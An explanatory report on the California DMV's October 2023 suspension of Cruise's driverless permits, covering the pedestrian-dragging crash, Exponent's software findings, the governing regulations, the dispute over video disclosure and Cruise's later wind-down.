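# California's Suspension of Cruise's Driverless Permits, October 24, 2023

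## The permits, the suspension rules and the crash of October 2, 2023

On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the two permits that allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary in San Francisco, to run cars on public roads with no one at the wheel. The suspensions took effect the same day and had no end date. The DMV had concluded that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about a crash on October 2, in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. A third permit, for testing with a safety driver, stayed in force, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

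Cruise was ten years old in October 2023. General Motors had bought it in 2016 and owned about 79 percent of its holding company. Cruise started a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which represented Cruise and General Motors, gives these dates in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with state regulators.

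### The permits

The DMV issues three permits for autonomous vehicles, and Cruise held all of them. The drivered testing permit, which Cruise held from 2015, covers trials with someone from the company in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The driverless testing permit, which Cruise held from October 2020, covers trials with that seat empty. Driverless trials require the company to keep a communication link open between each car and a remote operator, and to give police and fire departments a written plan for dealing with the car. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but the company may not charge them.

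A company needs a deployment permit to charge for rides. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which covers deployment as well as testing, defines deployment as use by the general public, or for sale, lease, paid transport or any other commercial purpose outside a testing program. The company must certify that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for California's roads. Cruise received its deployment permit on September 30, 2021. The permit limited the service to surface streets in designated parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph (California DMV, 2021).

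The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, also regulates robotaxi companies and issues its own permits. In February 2022, the CPUC (2022) allowed Cruise to charge for rides with a safety driver aboard. Companies in its autonomous vehicle programs must keep the matching DMV permit in good standing, as the CPUC (2023) noted when it expanded Cruise's authority the following year. A DMV suspension could therefore stop a paid driverless service without a CPUC vote.

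### The suspension rules in 2023

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits under Vehicle Code section 38750, which the legislature passed in 2012. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which halted deployment, and the department's parallel order on driverless testing (California DMV, 2023) both cite "violations pursuant to" subsection (d)(3). The wording is odd because (d)(3) contains no duty that a manufacturer could violate. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* (2019) allows the DMV, in that subsection, to adopt further regulations that it considers necessary for safe operation, in consultation with the California Highway Patrol, including rules for suspending, revoking or denying permits. The citation therefore shows the source of the DMV's authority but not what Cruise did wrong, which is covered by the regulations.

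Those regulations treat deployment and testing separately. For a deployment permit, section 228.20(a) requires 30 days' written notice before a suspension (which halts the permit until the DMV lifts it) or a revocation (which withdraws it). This slower route covers lapsed insurance, misleading information in the permit application, failure to report changes to that application, and breaches of the deployment rules in general. Section 228.20(b) lets the DMV skip the notice and suspend immediately on any of six grounds:

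1. The DMV has suspended or revoked the company's license as a vehicle manufacturer, distributor or remanufacturer.
2. The company deploys vehicles with autonomous functions that it did not disclose in its application.
3. The company has misrepresented "any information related to safety" where its vehicles' autonomous technology is concerned.
4. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, determines that the autonomous technology disables a safety system that federal law requires.
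5. The vehicles are under an open NHTSA recall that concerns their autonomous technology. The suspension then reaches only the recalled vehicles.
6. The DMV determines, from how the vehicles have performed, that they are not safe for the public's operation.

The DMV used two broad grounds against Cruise, ground 3 (misrepresentation) and ground 6 (performance). The misrepresentation ground does not require intent and covers any safety information, whereas the 30-day rule on misleading statements covers only the application. The performance ground sets no crash rate or other numerical standard that a company could check itself against.

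A company suspended without notice loses a month of operation and the chance to have a hearing before the suspension begins. With 30 days' notice, it has ten days to request that hearing. After an immediate suspension, it has five days to request one, and the DMV has up to 21 days to hold it. The company's cars stay parked in the meantime, and it must show why the suspension should not continue.

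For testing permits, section 227.42 lists its own grounds. The broadest is any act or omission that the DMV finds makes testing "an unreasonable risk to the public." The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice, but it "shall immediately suspend or revoke" a testing permit if the company is engaging in a practice such that "immediate suspension is required for the safety of persons on a public road." According to the filing histories in the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* and *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*, neither this section nor section 228.20 changed between April 2018 and the end of 2024.

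The DMV "may" suspend a deployment permit immediately if it finds one of the six grounds, but it "shall" suspend a testing permit immediately if it decides that safety requires it. How much "shall" binds the DMV is debatable, since the DMV itself judges what safety requires. Still, once it had found Cruise's cars unsafe under one permit, it would have struggled to explain leaving the company's other driverless cars on the road under another.

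Until the DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026, the only formal action it could take was to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The same paper describes Cruise's permit as "revoked", although the DMV suspended it. Before Cruise, the department had acted against one other company, Pony.ai, after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021.

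### August 2023

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could already give free driverless rides across the city around the clock, but it could charge only at night and in limited areas. Commissioner John Reynolds said the agency did "not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers, but that he believed in their potential to make roads safer.

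The next night, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked two narrow streets for about 15 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco’s North Beach streets clogged as long line of Cruise robotaxis* (2023). KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reports that Cruise later blamed pedestrians for deliberately interfering with the cars. In another incident, several Cruise cars hemmed in a garbage truck on Hayes Street, Mission Local (2023) reported.

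On the night of August 17, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, injuring the Cruise passenger. KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* (2023) reports Cruise's account that its car had a green light, buildings hid the cross street, and the emergency vehicle had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light. Cruise said its car detected the danger and braked, but too late to avoid the collision. A second Cruise car, with no passenger, hit another vehicle the same night.

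The DMV responded within a day. Cruise was to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, half its active fleet, until the department finished investigating and the company took corrective action. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) called this an order. In a statement printed by Mission Local, the DMV wrote that it had "requested" the cut and that Cruise had agreed. The DMV's wording fits the rules better, because they gave the department no power to order a smaller fleet. It still had leverage over Cruise because, as KQED reported, it reserved the right to suspend or revoke the company's permits if it found an unreasonable risk to public safety.

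### The crash

The fullest public account of what happened on October 2 comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Its engineers inspected the car and reviewed the recorded video and sensor data frame by frame. They relied on data and documents from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every part of the driving software. Cruise blacked out parts of the analysis as confidential before filing it with the Quinn Emanuel report. The timings and speeds below come from Exponent's analysis.

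At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car was waiting in the right-hand lane at a red light to cross Market Street. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver waited in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both set off. On the far side of the intersection a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver left the scene. The police later judged that driver "most at fault" and cited the pedestrian as well.

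| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan, after tumbling over its hood and roof | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
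| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| +1.78 | It stops, for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves forward again with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | The software registers a fault and begins an immediate stop | slowing |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop | 0 |

The DMV described the same sequence in its orders, with a top speed of 7 mph for the last movement.

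Exponent concluded that the Cruise car may have been unable to avoid hitting her. To stop in time, it would have had to request braking 0.78 seconds before contact, at the moment she landed in its lane about 21 feet ahead. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a human in the same position would probably have hit her too. The software had correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that possibility when planning the Cruise car's own path. Exponent counted this as a contributing factor. Braking within half a second of her landing could also have softened the impact, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

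The car's second movement, the pullover maneuver, had a different cause. When a Cruise car detects a contact, its software estimates the location and severity of the impact and selects a response. It estimates the location from tracking data collected just before the impact. The woman was then mostly hidden from the lidar, the laser sensors that supply this data, and only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane, was in view. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software classed a frontal collision as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision calls for an "outermost lane stop," in which the car drives to the edge of the road before it halts.

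The error that mattered was in the software's estimate of the woman's position. The software also no longer classified her consistently as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because after a collision it treats everything that is not a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

The California DMV requires applicants for a deployment permit to describe how a driverless car will stop safely if its technology fails, including by moving clear of the travel lanes where practicable. The regulations use the term "minimal risk condition" for the low-risk state a car falls back on in such a failure. Cruise designed the outermost lane stop to bring its cars to that condition, away from active traffic, after a triggering event. On October 2, the car began this routine while a person was underneath it.

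The car did not need to move to complete the routine, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabeled the lane's outer edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. Exponent listed the mapping error as a contributing factor and the side-collision error as the root cause. A correct map might have kept the car still despite the wrong classification, though Exponent did not say so.

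The software never recognized that someone was under the car. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped when it did because its left rear wheel had turned out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Exponent found no sensor or other hardware failure that could have contributed. When Cruise published the findings, it wrote that its internal analysis had identified the same causes. The company changed the software and filed a recall in November 2023. Exponent also compared the car's pullover maneuver with what a human driver would have done, and concluded that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

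## The DMV's case: what the two orders found and required

The DMV's case concerns what the Cruise car did after its first stop, when it drove on with the woman underneath, and what Cruise told the department about that movement the next day. The department did not blame Cruise for the first impact. It accepted in both orders that another vehicle had struck the woman, that she fell into the Cruise car's path and that the car braked hard.

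Staff from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise representatives on October 3 to discuss the crash. In the deployment order, the DMV wrote that the footage Cruise showed staff ended at the car's first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The department learned of the pullover maneuver from another government agency, asked Cruise for the additional footage and received it on October 13. The California DMV's (2023) testing order, issued the same day as the deployment order, contains the same account. Anita Gore, a DMV spokesperson, told CalMatters (2023) that the other agency was NHTSA.

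Cruise denied that it had withheld any footage. The Highway Patrol, which had attended the same meeting as the DMV, told CalMatters that it agreed with the facts in the orders but added no details of its own.

The DMV did not date NHTSA's tip, but it had probably arrived by October 10. That day the department asked Cruise for nine camera views, starting 60 seconds before the impact and ending when police told Cruise's remote operator to disable the car's autonomous mode. The request, which appears in the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed, would have covered everything after the first stop. Three days later Cruise uploaded what Quinn Emanuel calls the Full Video, a 45-second recording from nine cameras that shows both the impact and the pullover maneuver.

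### The deployment order

The DMV suspended the deployment permit on two grounds, unsafe performance and misrepresentation. Under section 228.20(b), either was enough for an immediate suspension. Even if Cruise had proved that it showed the whole video on October 3, the finding of unsafe performance would still have supported the order.

On the vehicles' performance, the DMV reasoned that the car raised a pedestrian's risk of further injury, and may have injured her further, by trying to pull over while she was beneath it. The DMV concluded that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe ..." in incidents involving pedestrians.

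The DMV drew a conclusion about "Cruise's vehicles" from a crash involving one car. Although the DMV did not say so, this inference depends on the fact that Cruise's cars, unlike human drivers, shared a programmed response to collisions. Exponent's later analysis traced the pullover maneuver to a software error rather than a hardware fault in that one car, which supports the inference.

Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. That record is evidence of how often the cars hit people, but it is almost no evidence of how they behave once someone is underneath. But a rare failure can still be a tolerable risk, and the DMV did not estimate how often this one might recur.

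The order is weakest in its wording. The regulation requires a determination that the vehicles "are not safe," but the DMV's stated reason was that they "may lack" an ability. The department could have cited other evidence about performance, such as the August collision with the fire truck, which it had been investigating, but it relied on the events of October 2 alone.

The misrepresentation ground is harder to apply. The DMV found that Cruise "failed to disclose" the pullover maneuver, but it did not identify a false statement or accuse anyone of intending to deceive. The best argument for calling this misrepresentation is that Cruise was briefing regulators on what its car had done. If the video ended at the first stop and nobody mentioned what came next, regulators would naturally conclude that the car had stayed there. However, the DMV's testing-permit rules refer to "any act or omission"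 of the company, and the deployment rule has no such phrase. Cruise could have argued that the DMV knew how to cover omissions and had not done so in the deployment rule.

### Why silence counted as a safety problem

In the deployment order, the California DMV also said the omission mattered for safety because it hindered the department's ability to "effectively and timely evaluate" whether Cruise's vehicles were operating safely. The department's regulations strengthen this point.

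The DMV approves a deployment permit based on test results and certifications that the company submits. The regulations in force in 2023, as published by the California DMV, also require each deployed car to carry a data recorder. The recorder has to capture only the 30 seconds before a collision, so the requirement doesn't cover the pullover maneuver, which came afterwards. If a car operating under a testing permit is in a collision, the company must report it within ten days and fully describe how it happened. The deployment rules don't require such a report. They require only a copy of the federal defect report if the company identifies a safety defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

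The car in the October 2 crash was operating under the deployment permit, so the DMV's rules would not have brought the second movement to the department's attention unless Cruise reported a defect. Otherwise, the department had to hear about the movement from Cruise or someone else, or know enough to ask.

This gap also helps Cruise's case. If no rule required a collision report, the duty to volunteer the information had to come from the ban on misrepresentation, which does not mention omissions. Officials thought the duty existed. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that, at a meeting on October 16, a DMV representative said Cruise had "misled" officials. A Highway Patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things even if they did not ask. Quinn Emanuel, although working for Cruise, also concluded that the company should have volunteered the information.

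### The testing order

The car in the crash was operating under Cruise's deployment permit, so to suspend the driverless testing permit, the DMV had to explain why the crash raised doubts about test cars that weren't involved. The DMV acknowledged this in the order, writing that the car's behavior "raises concerns" that vehicles under the testing permit also lacked the ability to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. It concluded that their continued operation posed an unreasonable risk to the public until it could determine whether they were safe.

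The argument in the testing order is more cautious than the one in the deployment order. The DMV suspended the deployment permit under a rule that requires it to have determined that the vehicles are unsafe, but in the testing order it treated its own uncertainty as a reason to keep them off the road. The difference is a little awkward because both orders carry the same date and rely on the same crash. The DMV did not say whether the test cars used the same collision response as the deployed ones. If they did, the department had as much reason to call them unsafe. Otherwise, the crash was weaker evidence about them.

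There was also a practical reason to act on both permits, although the DMV did not state it. If the DMV had suspended only the deployment permit, Cruise could have kept running driverless cars as long as it called the trips tests and charged no fares.

The testing order cites section 227.42(c), which requires the DMV to suspend a permit immediately if a company is "engaging in a practice" that endangers people on the road. The department did not say what the practice was. A single pullover maneuver does not fit the word "practice" well, so the DMV most plausibly meant operating driverless cars that could respond to a collision by driving on with a person trapped beneath them.

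The DMV had the Full Video for 11 days before it suspended the permits. On October 16 officials asked Cruise why the car had moved forward, whether a remote operator was connected to it, and whether the car had made the decision on its own. Cruise said that an operator was connected, that the car had made the decision itself, and that the operator's input came only after the final stop. The cars stayed on the road for another eight days. An agency about to halt a business without a prior hearing has good reason to check its facts, but neither order explains the delay. The DMV's complaint that Cruise had kept it from a "timely" evaluation fits the ten days before October 13 better than the eleven days after.

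The order's other ground, section 227.42(b)(5), covers any act or omission that the DMV finds makes testing an unreasonable risk. The DMV applied it to Cruise's silence on October 3, in nearly the same words as in the deployment order. This ground fits the facts better than misrepresentation does because it expressly includes omissions. On its own, however, it would have required the DMV to give Cruise 15 days' notice before a suspension, so the immediate halt to testing depended on the finding about danger on the road.

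In the report that Cruise filed, Quinn Emanuel treats the suspension as a single order and quotes only the two testing grounds for it. The passage omits the DMV's additional formal finding of misrepresentation.

### What Cruise had to stop

The deployment order required Cruise to "cease all commercial operations of autonomous vehicles on public roads." The testing order required it to stop operating all driverless test vehicles. Together they took about 150 robotaxis off San Francisco's streets, according to CalMatters. Bernard Soriano, the DMV's deputy director for policy, issued both orders, and neither included a fine.

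Cruise could keep testing on public roads with a safety driver, including trying out software changes. A literal reading of the rules might have barred this too. The California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit* requires a company with either kind of testing permit under suspension to cease "all testing of autonomous vehicles on public roads" until the DMV lifts the suspension. The department evidently took this to mean only testing under the suspended permit. Cruise could not carry passengers during tests with a safety driver, because the CPUC suspended its passenger authority for those cars too the same day.

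The DMV warned in both orders that police could impound any vehicle operated under a suspended permit. California's *Assembly Bill No. 87* (2018) allows this when a car is operating on autonomous technology after its owner, or the person in control of it, has received notice of the suspension. Officers may not stop a car solely to check whether it has a valid permit. To recover the car, the owner must show current registration, a driver's license if the car requires one, and either a valid permit or a sworn statement that the car will not drive itself on public roads without a permit.

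The California DMV announced the suspensions in a short press statement. It quoted the four grounds but did not mention the crash, the pedestrian or the video, so readers had to find the orders to learn the facts. The department said there was "no set time for a suspension" and that it would not reinstate the permits until Cruise had met its requirements "to the department's satisfaction."

The department also wrote in the statement that it could "immediately suspend or revoke permits" when there was an unreasonable risk to public safety. That is true of testing permits, but section 228.20(b), which lists the grounds for immediate action on deployment permits, provides only for suspension.

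### Notice and hearings

With ordinary notice, Cruise's driverless cars could have kept running for weeks, and its deployment permit might have lasted beyond the 30-day notice period. The California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit* requires the DMV to postpone a suspension if the company has asked for a hearing and the DMV has not held it and ruled by the effective date. The postponement lasts until the DMV rules. It does not apply to immediate suspensions.

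The dates below count from October 24, when Cruise received the suspension by email at 10:28 a.m.

| | Deployment permit | Driverless testing permit |
|---|---|---|
| End of the ordinary notice period | November 23 | November 8 |
| Last day to request a hearing | October 29 | December 23 |
| Deadline for the hearing | 21 days after the request, so November 19 at the latest | None in the DMV's rules |
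| Effect of a request on the suspension | None | None |

Five days was little time to prepare a case about a video, but the deployment rules promised a quick hearing. Even if Cruise had asked on the last day, the DMV would have had to hear the case before the ordinary notice period ended. The California Code of Regulations' *Demand for Hearing* gives a company 60 days to contest the suspension of a testing permit. It sets no date for the hearing and leaves the procedure to the state's general law on administrative hearings.

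The DMV's director would have conducted any hearing on the deployment permit or appointed a hearing officer from the department's staff to do so. The only issues would have been the grounds for suspension listed in section 228.20. Afterwards, the DMV could have ended the suspension or left it in place.

According to David Estrada, Cruise's head of government affairs, DMV director Steve Gordon told the company more than once just before the suspension that he had an "arms length relationship to the investigation" and did not know what action his staff would take. Gordon may have kept his distance because he might later have to hear Cruise's challenge.

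### Conditions for reinstatement

Cruise could get its permits back without winning a hearing by correcting the problems and applying for reinstatement. For a deployment permit, section 228.20(c) of the California Code of Regulations requires the DMV to lift the suspension after verifying that the company "has taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies" that led to it. Section 227.46 sets the same standard for testing permits. Neither section defines "appropriate action" or gives the DMV a deadline for deciding. The request form that came with the deployment order was no more specific, with room for a name, a signature and a date.

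The detail was in a separate list of reinstatement questions, which the DMV sent with the suspension. Quinn Emanuel summarizes eight of them in a footnote to the report that Cruise filed. Five concern the car and Cruise's safety work:

- a root cause analysis of the October 2 crash
- any changes Cruise had made since, with a demonstration of how it had tested and validated them
- changes to its safety procedures and hazard analysis involving vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians
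- updates to training that reflected the new procedures and covered interactions with vulnerable road users
- a full analysis of whether the car's actions after it had come to a complete stop were an unreasonable risk to safety

The other three concern disclosure:

- a detailed explanation of why the DMV did not receive all the incident data, unedited, from the start
- any changes in procedure that Cruise had made so that it would provide such data
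- all the material Cruise had given NHTSA for its investigation

None of the eight items sets a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. Cruise could answer all of them and still not know whether the DMV would decide it had done enough.

The request for an analysis of "unreasonable risk" put Cruise in a difficult position. If Cruise said the car's actions were an unreasonable risk, it would concede much of the DMV's case and come close to admitting the kind of safety defect that a company must report to federal regulators. If it said they were not, it would have to defend a car that had dragged a woman about 20 feet.

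The DMV had learned of the second movement from NHTSA. With the NHTSA material it requested, it could compare what Cruise had told each regulator.

In its question about incident data, the DMV assumed that Cruise had not initially shared all of it. On the day of the suspension, Cruise spokesperson Hannah Lindow told CalMatters that the company had shown the DMV the complete video "multiple times" on October 3. Cruise would have had to abandon that position to answer the question as written.

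## Cruise's response and the end of its driverless service

On October 23, the day before the suspension, Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of government affairs, was trying to find out why the DMV had gone quiet about the company's request to expand its San Francisco fleet. A political consultant asked a contact in the governor's office and reported back that the DMV was "pissed", did not believe it had seen the full video, and was considering revocation. That evening he called again to say that a suspension would come the next day. This account comes from the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed.

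David Estrada, Cruise's head of government affairs, then phoned DMV director Steve Gordon and told him that the company had played the Full Video several times on October 3. According to Estrada, Gordon replied that either Cruise had not shown it or its staff should have pointed out the dragging. By Gordon's reasoning, proving that the video had played would have done little to help Cruise.

Estrada called again the next morning with Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder and chief executive. Vogt later described the call as a "Hail Mary". He asked Gordon whether the DMV wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident" and said he had been committed to improving driver safety since he was 13. He repeated that Cruise had shown the Full Video but did not press the point. According to Estrada, Vogt also conceded that Cruise, in hindsight, should have paid proper attention to the car's movement after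 the impact, and took responsibility for that. The two men asked for more time, and Estrada asked about an appeal. Gordon said he would consider it. The order arrived at 10:28 a.m.

### The case Cruise made in public

Cruise conceded less in public. At 10:49 a.m. Vogt published a blog post titled "A detailed review of the recent SF hit-and-run incident". He wrote that the car had stopped, then tried to pull over "to avoid causing further road safety issues" and pulled the woman forward about 20 feet. He also wrote that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video".

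The blog's claim fits NHTSA best, because Cruise sent the agency the recording within hours of their October 3 meeting. The DMV received a copy only after asking for one. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) got its copy on October 19, in answer to a formal data request. In a declaration filed with the commission, an employee called the blog's claim inaccurate. Cruise's own staff also had reason to doubt it. About an hour before the post went up, Raman asked a colleague whether Cruise had shared the video with the CPUC. He answered, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer." The CPUC also disputes that Cruise offered the video.

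Cruise first argued that a human driver had caused the crash, a point the DMV had never disputed. But the argument helps explain Cruise's silence on October 3. Early news coverage had blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and Vogt told Gordon that his staff had gone into the meeting intent on correcting that account.

Cruise's dealings with other agencies gave it a better argument. It sent the Full Video to NHTSA, and that afternoon it also played the recording for San Francisco's transportation, police and fire officials, up to half a dozen times and without technical trouble. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, wrote to colleagues on October 24 that Cruise had no reason to show the video to some agencies and not others. Quinn Emanuel later called it "implausible" that the company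 would give NHTSA the recording while trying to conceal it from the DMV. These agencies talk to one another, as the DMV and NHTSA had about this crash.

This is good evidence against a plan to deceive the DMV, but the department had not alleged one and did not need to. What officials learned also depended heavily on what they noticed and asked. Cruise had not planned to raise the pullover maneuver at the San Francisco meeting, but officials there learned about it because they could see it clearly and asked about it.

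A Cruise spokesperson told KQED that the company was looking for ways to improve the car's response to "this kind of extremely rare event". In an online statement quoted by CalMatters, Cruise said it would add the crash to its simulation tests so that its cars could better judge whether to pull over or stay put. Cruise thus accepted that the car's response, which was the DMV's first concern, needed work.

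### Pause, recall and departures

Cruise stopped its driverless service in San Francisco on the day of the orders. On October 27 it told NHTSA by email that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets while it considered how to "earn public trust", and that no new incident had prompted the decision. According to *Cruise Control*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, Cruise had also been running driverless robotaxis in limited areas of Phoenix, Austin and Houston, where the California DMV had no authority. Cruise first planned to keep testing with safety drivers, which the DMV still permitted, but it later stopped ordinary manual driving and, for a time, this testing as well.

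On November 2, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. It reported that, because of a defect in its collision detection software, a car might try to pull over after some crashes when it should stay still. This could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise told NHTSA that it had written an update that would have kept the car stationary on October 2, and that it would install the update before returning any driverless car to service.

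The recall strengthened the DMV's case about the vehicles' performance. The department had judged all of Cruise's vehicles by the behavior of one, and nine days later Cruise reported the same fault across its driverless fleet. An open recall of autonomous technology is a separate ground for immediate suspension under section 228.20(b), which the DMV could have cited until Cruise installed the fix.

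Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on October 25 to examine its dealings with regulators, while Exponent conducted a technical inquiry. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents.

Vogt resigned in November. The chief product officer and the vice president of communications also left. Nine more people left in December, including leaders from the legal, government affairs, commercial operations and safety teams. On December 14, Cruise announced it was cutting 24 percent of its staff.

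General Motors took closer control of Cruise after the suspension. Until then, it had left Cruise largely independent to preserve its startup culture. By January 2024, General Motors' general counsel, Craig Glidden, was co-president of Cruise, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, was Cruise's non-executive chair. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reported that Barra had told analysts hours before the suspension that Cruise had "tremendous opportunity to grow and expand". Two people told Welch that Vogt, in the summer before the crash, had urged his staff to stand up to regulators as Elon Musk does at Tesla.

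### The apology of January 2024

On January 25, 2024, Cruise published the Quinn Emanuel report and said it accepted the firm's conclusions and would act on all its recommendations. Cruise reprinted the firm's main findings word for word in its statement, including one that the suspension resulted from a "self-inflicted wound" by senior leaders and employees. Three months earlier, Vogt had asked Gordon why the DMV would suspend a permit over a human driver's crash. The company also said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for "breaching the trust of our regulators, the media, and the public".

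In October, Cruise argued that it had shown regulators the video, but in January it accepted that showing a video was not enough. It did not concede that it had tried to mislead anyone, since Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish this. Cruise also wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman in the first impact, a stronger claim than Exponent's conclusion that the car may have been unable to avoid her.

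By then Cruise had material for many of the reinstatement questions that the DMV had sent with the suspension.

| What the DMV asked for | Step by Cruise that could help answer it |
|---|---|
| Root cause of the crash | Exponent's analysis |
| Changes since the crash, with a demonstration of testing | The software update in the recall |
| Whether the car's second movement was an unreasonable risk | The recall report, which treats the behavior as a defect |
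| Why the DMV did not get all the data at the start | The Quinn Emanuel report |
| New procedures for sharing data | A promise to follow Quinn Emanuel's recommendations, including a dedicated regulatory team |
| Everything Cruise had given NHTSA | A promise to cooperate fully with both agencies |
| Safety procedures and hazard analysis for vulnerable road users | A new post of chief safety officer |
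| Training on those procedures | Nothing specific in the January statement |

The last two rows, on how Cruise would keep its cars from hurting other pedestrians, have the least detail. Quinn Emanuel could not fill them in because its brief excluded vehicle safety, and the training it recommended was for managers and employees who deal with regulators. The software update came closer to what the DMV wanted, but the department had asked Cruise to demonstrate that it had tested and validated its changes, and a statement that the update would have worked on October 2 does not do that. Cruise may have given the DMV more in private.

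### No record of a hearing or an application

The DMV sent the deployment order with forms to request a hearing and to request reinstatement. No public record shows that Cruise filed either form or challenged the testing order.

The available evidence weakly suggests that there was no hearing. According to *Cruise Control*, the company paused its operations nationwide "instead" of appealing, but the article cites no source for that. Quinn Emanuel's account of communications with the DMV after the suspension covers only the blog post. The DMV's files might settle the matter, but the department has withheld at least some of them. When a journalist at 404 Media requested its records of the crash, the DMV replied that state law exempts investigatory files compiled for licensing purposes from disclosure (Koebler 2023, *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)*). It could withhold a hearing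 request or a reinstatement application on the same grounds.

Cruise had practical reasons not to contest the suspension. At a hearing run by the DMV, it would have had to dispute DMV and Highway Patrol staff's account of the video, and winning that point would not have been enough to get its permits back. Cruise had also stopped running driverless cars everywhere within three days of the orders, so a quick win would have restored permits it did not intend to use.

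### Back on the road with drivers

Cruise returned to the road in April 2024 with a small fleet of human-driven cars in Arizona, according to *GM's Cruise to Begin Testing Autonomous Vehicles in California* (Babu, 2024). By September it had cars driving themselves under supervision in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston. It also had Steve Kenner as chief safety officer, Marc Whitten as its new chief executive, and an agreement to offer robotaxis through Uber from 2025, Government Technology (2024) reported. General Motors put another $850 million into Cruise in June.

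Cruise returned to California later and on a smaller scale. On September 19, 2024, it said it was sending manually driven cars to map Sunnyvale and Mountain View, south of San Francisco, and would begin supervised tests of up to five cars in the fall. It would not drive in San Francisco, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Robotaxis Returning to California After Accident*. Cruise described the work as research and development and said it was still talking with California regulators.

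Cruise could return to Bay Area streets without the DMV restoring any permit, because the suspension had never covered testing with a safety driver. A CPUC spokesperson told NBC Bay Area that the driverless testing and deployment permits "remain suspended" (*Autonomous vehicle company Cruise back on Bay Area streets, with limitations*). There was no timeline for lifting the suspensions. Cruise was progressing faster in Texas. By October 22, it had moved the safety drivers in some of its Houston cars from behind the wheel to the front passenger seat, Fortune (2024) reported.

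General Motors announced on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi development and combine Cruise's technical teams with its own to work on driver assistance and autonomy for personal vehicles. The California State Assembly's 2026 paper puts the decision in October 2024, apparently by mistake. The company cited an increasingly competitive market and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, as S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* reported.

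The suspension was not among those reasons, and it is hard to tell how much it contributed. It had barred Cruise from driverless service in San Francisco for more than 13 months, while Waymo kept its permits. But California's orders did not stop Cruise from running driverless cars in Texas or Arizona, and in late October it was still working to resume driverless operations there. General Motors also kept funding Cruise well after the suspension, so the orders alone did not cause it to leave.

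By March 2025, Cruise was not on any of the California DMV's three lists of permit holders, including the one for testing with a safety driver (California DMV, 2025). The DMV gave no reason in the lists. In a paper for a hearing on June 8, 2026, the California State Assembly said that Cruise "never regained its permit to operate without a human driver".

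## Where the accounts conflict, and what the evidence shows

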